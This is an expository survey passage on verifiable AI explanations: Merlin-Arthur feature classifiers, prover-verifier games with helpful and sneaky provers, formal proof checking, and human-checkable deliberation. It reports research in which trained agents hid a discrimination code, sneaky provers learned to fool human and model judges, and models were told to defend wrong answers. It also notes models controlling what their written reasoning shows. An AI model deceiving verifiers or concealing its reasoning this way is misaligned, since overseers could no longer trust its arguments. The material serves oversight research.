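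Suppose ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.02 and the classes are balanced. If κ/α is 10, the precision is at least 0.95 − 0.2/1.15, or about 0.78.

| κ/α | Average precision is at least | Selections reveal at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.27 | nothing guaranteed |

The last column uses a second inequality. On average, learning that an input contains Merlin's selection reduces the uncertainty about its class by at least

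H(class) − H_b(precision), with H_b(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

For two balanced classes, H(class) is 1 bit and H_b(0.776) is 0.767 bits, so the difference is 0.23 bits. One can use a lower bound on the precision in this calculation only if the bound exceeds 0.5. A bound of 0.27 would appear to give 0.16 bits, but the true precision could be 0.5, in which case the selections might carry no information about the class.

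Even the best row describes an average, and if the average precision is 0.93, Markov's inequality guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 in only about 65% of cases. The rest could have much less informative explanations, and the theorem can't be used to identify them.

Sampling error matters less, because about 21,900 test cases from each class are enough to estimate both error rates in both classes to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But the same agents would have had the same error rates in any row of the table, so this kind of test can't show which row applies.

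### Can anyone show that κ is small?

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is never larger than the number of different features that a single case can contain. This cap is usually too high to be useful. If Merlin shows a patch of fixed size from a 784-pixel image of a digit, the patch has at most about 784 possible positions. With κ = 784 and α = 1, the bound in the example above guarantees only that precision is at least 0.007. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 with that cap would require a soundness error below about one in 15,700. If Merlin may choose any set of pixels, the cap grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

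They therefore assume that κ and α are moderate constants. Their main argument for κ is that Merlin and Arthur would have to find a suitable set of features that also works on new data. An intricate set of pixels that happens to fit the training images wouldn't help them on the test images.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies how hard that discovery is. In the proof, Merlin and Arthur collude to use the least informative features they can while keeping both error rates acceptable. The proof turns each vertex of a graph into a case outside the class and each edge into two cases inside it. For each edge, Merlin can choose an honest feature, which occurs only in that edge's two cases, or a deceptive one, which also occurs in the cases for the edge's endpoints and has a precision of 1/2.

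Each deceptive feature lets Morgana fool Arthur in two outside cases, and the permitted soundness error limits the number of cases exposed this way to some k. If each outside case is drawn as a dot and each deceptive feature as a line joining two dots, lines that share dots expose fewer cases. The colluders do best by finding the k dots with the most lines among them, which is the NP-hard densest k-subgraph problem. Under a further conjecture about dense networks, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of features.

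This protection is weak. For a million features, m^(1/8) is about 5.6, so the theorem would still allow an efficient method that always achieved a sixth of the maximum. The theorem also concerns the hardest datasets, and a particular dataset may be easy to exploit. Wäldchen cautions that the result doesn't rule out deception. The result makes large, deliberate exploitation of κ less plausible, but it doesn't give a value of κ for the bound.

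### An adversary that is too weak

A small α is a more practical worry, because α depends on the algorithm used as Morgana. On small tables, the algorithm can play the role perfectly by trying every set of columns (there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14, for example), so α can be set to 1. On images, Morgana has to be a heuristic.

Wäldchen and colleagues give an artificial example in which Merlin's task is easy and Morgana's is very hard. Every image in class A has exactly k nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a partner image in class B that contains the same k pixels and many other nonzero ones. Merlin shows all k nonzero pixels for class A and any k + 1 nonzero pixels for class B. Arthur adds up the values or counts the pixels, and is always right. The pixels Merlin shows for class A are useless as evidence, since the partner image contains them too.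 But to exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels in the partner image that add up to s, which is NP-hard. The measured soundness error and α could therefore both be close to zero.

They expect such extreme differences to be rare in real data and propose an audit on this basis. A regulator could require a company's hiring classifier to reach high completeness and soundness, with the auditor supplying Morgana. If the classifier passes, the auditor can inspect Merlin's selections for race, sex or close substitutes. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the auditor's Morgana searches. Suppose κ is 1 and the auditor's Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as the company's Merlin. Then κ/α is 10, and the guaranteed precision falls from 0.93 to 0.78 for the same measured errors.

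Arthur also has to judge each selection separately. In a debate, where it sees Merlin's and Morgana's selections together, it can classify correctly from uninformative features. Suppose every case is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4) in class A. The 3 also occurs in (3, 2) and the 4 in (5, 4), both in class B. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes the largest pair that fits everything it has seen. From the 3, Arthur correctly infers (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, it confirms that inference. Arthur is always right, although neither number is evidence for class A.

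### Trying to hide discrimination

To test whether the game can expose a hidden motive, Wäldchen and colleagues used census records that include a person's sex. They left out marital status and relationship, which are close substitutes for sex. They trained the agents to accept only men, let Merlin show just one column of each record, and penalised Merlin for showing "sex".

Without a soundness requirement, a moderate penalty for showing "sex" was enough to make Merlin use a code. It showed the level of education for men and the weekly working hours for women, and Arthur kept discriminating successfully. Morgana could easily have exploited this code by swapping the two columns. When the agents also had to reach a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex" and incurred the penalty. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin hid "sex" again, but Arthur's accuracy fell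 to 45%, which is no better than chance.

Six common attribution methods failed a comparable test. For each method, an ordinary network was trained to predict a person's sex from data that included a column for sex, and to keep the method's attribution to that column low. These networks were more than 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network that couldn't see the column, so they must have relied on it. None of the attributions highlighted it strongly.

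Adding marital status and relationship to the records let Merlin get around the penalty. Even with the soundness requirement and the larger penalty, Arthur was right 71% of the time, mostly because Merlin showed the relationship column, where an entry such as "husband" reveals the person's sex. The theorem permits this because the column is informative, but people have to decide whether relying on it counts as discrimination.

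### Testing the bound on digits

The bound is useful because nobody can measure precision directly when selections rarely repeat. Wäldchen and colleagues checked it on small selections from MNIST digits, which do repeat often enough to measure precision, with Arthur distinguishing 2 from 4 or 6 from 9. In one example, all 13 images containing the pixels Merlin had selected from a 4 were fours. For a selection from a 2, all 16 matching images were twos.

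The measured precision was above the calculated bound at every selection size. The two were close for larger selections, but the bound dropped sharply for very small ones. One reason is that Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the digits when it saw only a few pixels, and the bound is based on the class with the worse results. The bound was also pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because Morgana could search each test image directly while Merlin could only apply what it had learned.

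These results show that the trained agents didn't exploit whatever correlation there was. Wäldchen and colleagues take them as evidence that κ and α are moderate for these data, but a large κ/α allows uninformative selections without forcing the agents to use them, so the measured precision could be high either way.

A separate experiment with five digits isolated the effect of the adversary, Morgana, using an estimate of how much Arthur learned from Merlin's choice of pixels beyond the information the pixels themselves contained. Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when Merlin selected so few pixels that they were uninformative, so the agents were using a code. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, the extra information from Merlin's choice fell to zero, and Arthur made more mistakes on small selections.

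### Informative features need not be causes

A selected feature can be precise because of a bias in the data. In one well-known photograph collection, boats nearly always appear on water, so water is strong evidence for "boat". Morgana can't exploit this, because the collection has hardly any pictures of water without boats. Wäldchen and colleagues extend the theorem to this case and show that a selected feature is, with high probability, either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the test data. An odd selection can therefore help to locate a flaw in the data, provided someone notices that it is odd.

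The guarantee also concerns the true classes in the data, not the computation inside Arthur. It doesn't show why Merlin selected a particular part of the input, or how Arthur got from that part to the answer. The theorem applies only to data with two classes in which the input determines the class.

### Playing the game with concepts

The pixel version fails on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with *concepts*, numbers meant to correspond to something a person can name. A separate, frozen network called the concept encoder first turns each image into a list of these numbers. Merlin and Morgana then choose a few of them, and Arthur either classifies the image from those alone or rejects it.

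The experiments used two encoders. The first was for CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-drawn scenes whose classes depend on combinations of objects. It had learned without labels to describe each object by properties such as size and shape, and the provers chose 12 of the 64 values. The second, for photographs, was CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It scored how similar each photograph was to each of 10,000 common words and phrases, and the provers chose 32 of the scores. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and COCOLogic, whose classes follow logical rules about what a picture contains.

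| Dataset | Completeness, pixel game | Completeness, concept game | Soundness, concept game | Accuracy of an ordinary image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |

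The last column makes the concept game look better than it should on photographs, because CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images. A fairer baseline is Arthur's accuracy before the game, when it could use all 10,000 scores. That accuracy was 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 81.4% on COCOLogic and 77.1% on ImageNet. Working from 32 selected concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about 3, 6 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

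When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Even a small weight on Morgana's loss restored soundness to near the values in the table, with almost no change in completeness.

Those values may be too favourable, since they measure soundness only against the Morgana trained alongside Arthur. In the digit experiments of Wäldchen and colleagues, a network playing Morgana tended to stop learning properly once Arthur was hard to fool, and it needed time to recover when Arthur developed a new weakness. An optimiser found such weaknesses at once. A soundness of 99.99% could therefore mean that Arthur is robust or that Morgana is weak, and running a new search on each test image would help show which.

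### How much of the guarantee carries over

Turan and colleagues apply the theorem to many classes by treating each class as a two-way question, such as "candle or not". The bound holds for each class separately, with that class's own values of κ, α, B and the two error rates, but doesn't cover the choice among all the classes at once. They don't calculate the bound for any of their experiments, and they describe the theory as motivation for the method, not as a certificate for its results.

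Suppose the three classes of the smaller CLEVR-Hans set are equally common, each has the average completeness error of 1.1%, and the soundness error is exactly zero. The precision is then at least 0.989 for each class, and the selections reveal at least 0.83 of the 0.92 bits in each two-way question. These bounds hold for any κ because κ multiplies a soundness error of zero. But testing cannot establish that an error is exactly zero, and any error the test missed is multiplied by κ/α.

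On ImageNet the same calculation guarantees no information. Only one image in a thousand belongs to a given class, so the answer to "candle or not" has an entropy of just 0.011 bits. The precision would have to be above 0.999 for the inequality to guarantee any information, but a completeness error of 33% alone limits the bound on precision to 0.67.

Turan and colleagues also suggest that κ can't exceed the number of active concepts in an image. But the original proof counts the features a prover could send, and here each feature is a set of concepts. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 concepts out of 64, so the original proof doesn't show that κ is small.

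With CLIP, it is unclear what precision even means, because two images share a selection only if they have exactly the same score on all 32 chosen concepts, which almost never happens with continuous scores.

### Shortcuts and the concept encoder

In one version of CLEVR-Hans, the training scenes contain a deliberate shortcut that is absent from the test scenes. For example, the large cubes in one class are always grey. With three classes and only these scenes for training, the concept game reached 94.2% on the test, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary nonlinear classifier that used the same concepts. The adversary couldn't expose the shortcut because it was informative in the scenes the adversary had. When 1% of the training and validation scenes were free of the shortcut, the concept game rose to 97.1%, while the ordinary classifier stayed at 94.8%. With seven classes, the concept game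 scored higher than the classifier in both conditions.

The analysis starts from the encoder's scores, so it can't detect errors in how the encoder turns an image into concepts. For ImageNet's "cowboy hat", the concepts Merlin selected most often were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". Arthur received CLIP's similarity scores for those words, which doesn't mean that the pictures showed a rodeo or boots. For "candle", the list was "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The theorem doesn't connect the score for "yen" with the Japanese currency, even if that score is precise evidence of a candle.

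## What is guaranteed when the explanation is a written argument?

Merlin can justify a classification by selecting part of the input, but the reasons for some answers don't appear in the input. For example, if a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, it lent 168 in total. The reason is a calculation, so the explainer has to write it out. Language models do this readily, and a reader can check the steps. A successful check could mean that the answer is right, that the steps support it, or that the model followed those steps to reach it, and a guarantee that the answer is right doesn't cover the other two.

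### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a powerful network to supply evidence to a weaker one. The prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth is, and the verifier tries to give the correct answer. If x is the question, y the correct answer, z the prover's message and p the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, training minimises

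verifier's loss = E[ −log p(y | x, z) ],

prover's loss = E[ −log p("yes" | x, z) ].

The two networks cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and oppose each other when it is "no", so a single prover plays the roles of both Merlin and Morgana.

The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier will learn from anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both commit at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores them, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

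The game works as intended if the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question and the prover then responds optimally. Anil and colleagues prove that such a pair is at an equilibrium exactly when it forms a complete and sound proof system, assuming that at least one complete and sound rule is available to the verifier. With any other rule, the verifier would make errors. It could remove them by switching to a complete and sound rule, because the prover would then send correct proofs.

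In one experiment, the verifier could see only part of a small image and had to judge the colour of a plus sign somewhere in it. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised the messages to fool it. The verifier resisted almost all of these attacks, whereas one trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

The theorem holds under narrower conditions than the experiment suggests. The prover must follow a deterministic rule, and the verifier must randomize over deterministic rules. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the correspondence between equilibria and valid proof systems fails when these restrictions are relaxed. They construct a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

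What a verifier can check in principle depends on the game. A single message from the prover is enough for the class NP, where true claims have short proofs. Many rounds of messages extend this to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Adding a second prover extends it further.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. They prompted one language model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. In many experiments, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The helpful prover has to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover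 has to write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts. In the game they analyse, a solution that fits the assigned role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards.

Their theorem again concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. This equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover is always correct and fully convincing, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. The theorem assumes that provers can use any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, but language models produce random outputs and can represent only some mappings. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium efficiently, so the support for the trained system is experimental.

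When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. When the game was used for training instead, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. A pilot study with some design flaws found that they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game also produces a prover that is skilled at deceiving people.

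Verifiers with much less compute than the prover also became harder to fool. After the first of five rounds, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps, but those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

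### Separating the solver from the writer

Training a prover to write readable solutions makes it less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and they suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

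A *solver* first learns to get the right answer, in whatever style works, and then stays fixed. A *translator* uses the problem and the solver's working to write a solution that is easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier sees the problem and the translator's solution, and gives the solution a score v between 0 and 1.

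Write τ for the faithful translator's text and τ′ for the sneaky one's. The verifier maximises

R_V = −½ · E[ l( v(τ), 1 if τ's answer is correct, else 0 ) + l( v(τ′), 1 if τ′'s answer is correct, else 0 ) ],

where the loss l is zero only if the score equals the second number. The translator maximises

R_T = ½ · E[ r( v(τ), 1 if τ keeps the solver's answer, else 0 ) + r( v(τ′), 1 if τ′'s answer is wrong, else 0 ) ].

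The reward r is always higher when the role condition holds than when it doesn't, and when the condition holds, r rises with the score.

Kim and Lee prove that the three strategies form an equilibrium led by the verifier exactly when three properties hold: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier gives a score of 1 to every correct answer from the faithful translator (completeness), and the verifier gives 0 to every possible text with a wrong answer (soundness). Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require the solver to always be right.

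The proof goes in both directions. Suppose first that the three properties hold and the sneaky translator always argues for a wrong answer. The verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve. If the solver is right, the faithful translator already earns the highest possible reward. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator can't score above 0 with any text that gives the solver's answer, and giving a different answer would break the role condition and earn less. The sneaky translator can't get any wrong answer accepted, so no player gains by changing its strategy.

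Suppose the game is at an equilibrium. A perfect classifier, which scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, would have zero loss, so a verifier that leads must also have zero loss. It must therefore score the faithful translator's correct answers 1. Every text with a wrong answer must score 0, because otherwise the sneaky translator would gain by writing one that scored higher. The faithful translator must also keep the solver's answer, because if it had changed the answer, it would gain by restoring it.

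The perfect classifier can solve the problem itself, so it only has to compare final answers. It would accept any text that ends in 168, whether or not the text contains a valid calculation. Because this verifier is complete and sound, the theorem allows an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the argument. "Faithful" in the theorem means that two final answers match, which is neither behavioural nor mechanistic faithfulness to the solver's reasoning.

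A verifier that couldn't solve the problem alone would have to use the argument, but the theorem doesn't require the verifier to be this weak. If it did, someone would first have to show that such a weak verifier can achieve zero loss. In the experiments, the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the solver and translator had 7 billion, but a smaller model is not necessarily worse at school arithmetic.

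### What the translator's results mean

On 1,024 test problems, the translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This required little skill, because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and a direction to end with it. The solver's accuracy was 57.0% and the translator's was 56.9%, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A prover trained with a version of the older method solved only 22.3%.

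That last comparison overstates the advantage of separating the two jobs. The solver could work through a problem before the translator wrote anything, whereas the older method's prover had to write its checkable solution immediately. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the difference. They also used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, whose own game lost about 20 percentage points rather than 35.

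The evidence for soundness is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had improved, but soundness must hold for every possible text. The training reward also departs from the theorem. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator earns less for more convincing solutions among those with above-average scores. No human readers judged whether the final texts were easier to check.

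The library problem gives some reason for doubt. The solver computed 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator reproduced both steps. After eight rounds, it wrote that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote the same two figures but gave the answer 126.

The two arguments differ only in their last number. To tell them apart, a verifier has to infer from the question that the answer is a total and add the numbers itself. Training had removed the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one, and the rewards gave the translator no incentive to keep it. This is a single example, though, and a reader could easily do the addition.

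### Guarantees for each accepted answer

Users can't tell from an answer whether training has reached an equilibrium. The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, such as the one that answers Bob's algebra question, avoid this problem because people write the verifier by hand and keep it fixed. Training changes only the prover, so the verifier stays sound even if training fails.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer with an acceptable proof for 60% of questions and a wrong answer for the rest, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1/1,000. Wrong answers then make up at most 0.0004/0.6004 of accepted answers, or about one in 1,500. If a learned verifier accepted a tenth of the wrong answers, one in 16 accepted answers would be wrong, and a prover that found a weakness in the verifier could raise that share further.

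Hammond and Adam-Day nevertheless want the verifier to learn its checks, because for many tasks nobody can write down a formal specification. Their main example is a verifier that judges whether a program does what a plain-language description asks for. If training minimises the average error, the verifier will be right about most programs but may still accept some faulty ones whenever a prover offers them. Training against the worst case aims to make the chance of being fooled low for every program. However, the worst case can be measured only on the labelled examples available, so a guarantee for every program would need a further argument about unseen programs.

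Even a perfectly sound verifier is of little use if the prover can't produce a proof it accepts. In November 2026, Shu and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could prove claims to a formal verifier in 100 tasks. The proof systems had a soundness error of at most 2^−23, or about one in 8.4 million. All the claims were true, so every failure meant that the agent had not produced an acceptable proof of a true claim.

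Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 tasks on average, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On the 40 tasks that required several rounds of messages, Sol averaged 21 passes and Terra 9. In the runs that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol had found the right method for eight of the multi-round tasks it failed, and Terra for seven. Agents also failed tasks because of mistakes with the message format, the tools or the time limit.

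Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes on these tasks from 9 to 14. Describing how the particular problem was constructed and giving a strategy for solving it raised them to 22. In a separate test on 18 simpler tasks, removing all tools except the link to the verifier reduced Sol's passes from 12 to 2. Acceptance by such a verifier is therefore strong evidence for the claim, but rejection is only weak evidence against it.

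### What a Lean proof certifies

One of the verifiers in these tests was Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean checks every inference, without random questions or a trained judge. Barring a bug in the checker or a questionable axiom, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement is true, even if nothing is known about the prover.

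Two gaps remain. The first is between the formal statement and the question somebody asked. Lean would accept a proof that 42 + 3 × 42 = 168, and also a proof that 3 × 42 = 126. If a model presented the second equation as its formal version of the library problem, its answer would be wrong even though the proof was valid. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the question meant.

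The second gap is that the proof doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have found the steps in the order they appear, tried thousands of other steps first, or recalled the answer from its training data and then built a proof to fit. Each of these could produce exactly the same Lean file.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most arguments never reach a proof checker, and a person or another language model has to judge them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a fallible person can still obtain a guarantee. The person asks the model for details about a fixed claim and checks them one at a time. Let q be an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c a lower bound on the chance that the person executes the check correctly. If every botched check passes, a false claim survives a round with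 probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c · (1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it if the value reaches 1/δ within the permitted rounds.

If a claim is false, the value grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so its expectation never rises and stays at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the value ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. This bound holds for each false claim and any strategy the model uses, including one that adapts to earlier questions.

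For a true claim, the model also has to answer adequately. If it does so with probability at least a in every round, and K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the person accepts with probability at least (a · c)^K. The review counts as an interactive proof in the classical sense only if this bound exceeds δ by a sufficient margin and a verifier with limited computing time can carry out the checks.

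Meeting one of the two requirements can make the other harder to meet. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule violates none of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule violates one requirement, checking a requirement at random exposes the violation with probability 1/100, so q is 0.99. If the person executes 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and limiting false acceptance to 5% requires 332 passed checks. The chance of executing all 332 correctly could be as low as 0.9^332, which is less than one in a trillion. The review would be sound, but it would guarantee almost no chance of accepting a schedule that meets every requirement.

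Stronger checks avoid this. A person can test whether one table of numbers is the matrix product of two others by multiplying all three by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, the person does each check correctly about 99% of the time. With five checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a correct one is at least 91%. Multiplying everything out once would catch any error if done correctly, but it is harder to do correctly, and the limit on false acceptance is then 6.2%.

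The paper assumes these reliabilities for its example and doesn't measure them. The theorems require a value of c that holds in every round and for every response, including an accurate one worded to confuse. An average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish such a value, and no one has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

### Questions beyond the verifier's knowledge

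Language models can replace the human verifier in experiments, but none of these guarantees then hold. In *Trust but Verify*, the prover defends an answer with a few separate claims, and the verifier accepts, rejects or questions the weakest one. The table shows how often the verifier accepted answers that the prover never changed. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and the runs on Humanity's Last Exam used 513 multiple-choice questions.

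| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% (7 of 47) | 67% (101 of 151) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% (2 of 45) | 54% (83 of 153) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% (134 of 417) | 25% (24 of 96) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% (110 of 298) | 73% (158 of 215) |

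A small verifier can be useful without having the answer. On the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the answers, but all of those were right. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to the long derivations in chemistry, where a verifier can detect a wrong sign or a step that doesn't follow.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku questioning claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't evaluate. That fits the numbers, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The stronger pair was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

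These provers were defending answers they had chosen themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports a test in which Sonnet was given the correct answer to each GPQA question and told to argue for a wrong one. Sonnet convinced Haiku in 12 of 198 cases (6%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to maintain a convincing defence, it succeeded in 18 (9%). These rates apply only to these two instructions. A prover trained against Haiku, as the sneaky provers were against their verifiers, might succeed considerably more often.

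### A valid argument is not an account of the reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility is about whether a reader can verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". A legible step-by-step solution is therefore not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer, even if the model wrote the steps first. Earlier research had found that such reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer.

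The case for reading a model's written reasoning as a report of how it reached its answer has since weakened. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a model can do a step without writing it down, the step's absence from the text is no evidence that the model skipped it. A written step also doesn't show that the answer depended on it, just as the alarm software may never read agent 3's signal even when that signal is enough to sound the alarm.

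This does not weaken a sound verifier's guarantee, which does not depend on where the argument came from. But people who use the text to learn about the model need other evidence, such as whether the answer changes when somebody alters a step. In the library problem, one could replace 126 with 130 in the translator's text and let the translator continue. It would probably still finish with 168, because that number was in its instructions.

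When the solver and translator are separate, readers see text from the translator, which didn't solve the problem and wrote after the answer existed. The translator is told to give the same reasoning as the solver's working, but the rewards depend only on the final answer and the verifier's score. The solver's working is the better place to start for anyone who wants to know how the system reached its answer, though it may be incomplete too.

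Separating the solver from the translator may still be better for oversight than training the solver to write persuasively. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's working could teach the model to hide its intentions. If only the translator is under that pressure, the solver's working keeps whatever value it has as evidence.

The difference matters most when people want to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a bank requires a minimum income, and its model rejects an applicant who earns too little. The model could supply a valid formal proof that the application breaks this rule, even if it had actually based the rejection on the applicant's postcode. The rejection would be correct under the bank's rules, but the model might also reject a neighbour with a sufficient income, and the first applicant's proof would give no warning of that.

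## Can explanations of a trained team of agents be proved correct?

A team of trained robots doesn't produce a written argument that anyone can check, so if an operator asks why the robots never clear the obstacle first, someone has to infer the answer from their behavior. The 2023 method of Boggess and colleagues does this by merging sampled runs of the team into an abstraction and searching it with a model checker. The method's correctness proof has a gap for each of the two answers the method can give. The most solid proofs so far are about simple sets of rules that replace the trained networks.

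### From a question to a list of reasons

In the plan the operator sees, robots II and III first put out the fire, then robots I and II clear the obstacle, and finally robots I and III rescue the victim. The operator might prefer that robots I and II clear the obstacle first, robot I then rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III put out the fire last.

The program first builds the abstraction by running the trained policy. It uses the rewards to detect completed tasks, since a robot gets a positive reward only when it completes one. An abstract state has nine yes-or-no entries, one for each robot-task pair. Whenever a sampled run moves from one abstract state to another, the program adds that transition and estimates its probability from how often it occurs.

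The program then translates the operator's question into temporal logic:

P>0 [ ◇( I and II clear the obstacle ∧ ◇( I rescues the victim ∧ ◇( II and III put out the fire ) ) ) ]

Here ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". A model checker searches the abstraction for a path that satisfies the formula. Because any probability above zero is enough, the estimated probabilities don't affect the answer, and a transition seen once counts as much as one seen a thousand times.

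If no path fits, the program samples further. It scores each abstract state by how many steps of the query the path to that state has fulfilled, then starts new runs from real situations recorded in the highest-scoring states. If states tie, it chooses those it has sampled least. In the experiments, it made ten such runs of up to 50 steps each.

If there is still no path, the program looks for reasons. In this example the query fails at its first step, so the program compares the abstract states in which robots complete the obstacle task with all other abstract states, and computes a minimal formula that separates the two groups. The formula is that robots I and II have cleared the obstacle and robots II and III have put out the fire. A robot can complete only one task at a time, so robot II must have put out the fire earlier. The operator reads that the robots can't clear the obstacle because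 they must put out the fire first.

The program then moves the fire to the front of the query and checks again. This time the rescue fails because robot I needs robot III's help. The program reports this need as the second reason, adds robot III to the query, finds a matching path and stops.

### Speed and usefulness

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated team. The table shows the largest setting of each. In the fourth kind, some agents must stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for the others.

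| Task | Agents | Tasks to complete | Abstract states | Time for a feasible query | Time for an infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Foraging | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Nine agents and five tasks allow 2^45 combinations of entries, or about 35 trillion, but the sampled runs reached only 132 of them. A well-trained team mostly repeats itself, which keeps the search small. Infeasible queries take longer because the program has to make the extra runs and then explain each failure, and every setting in the table had three failures. These experiments measured the program's speed, not how often its answers were right.

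Each of the 88 participants in the user study saw the robots' plan, an alternative that the robots could not carry out, and an explanation of why they couldn't. Participants then judged whether a third plan was feasible. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method.

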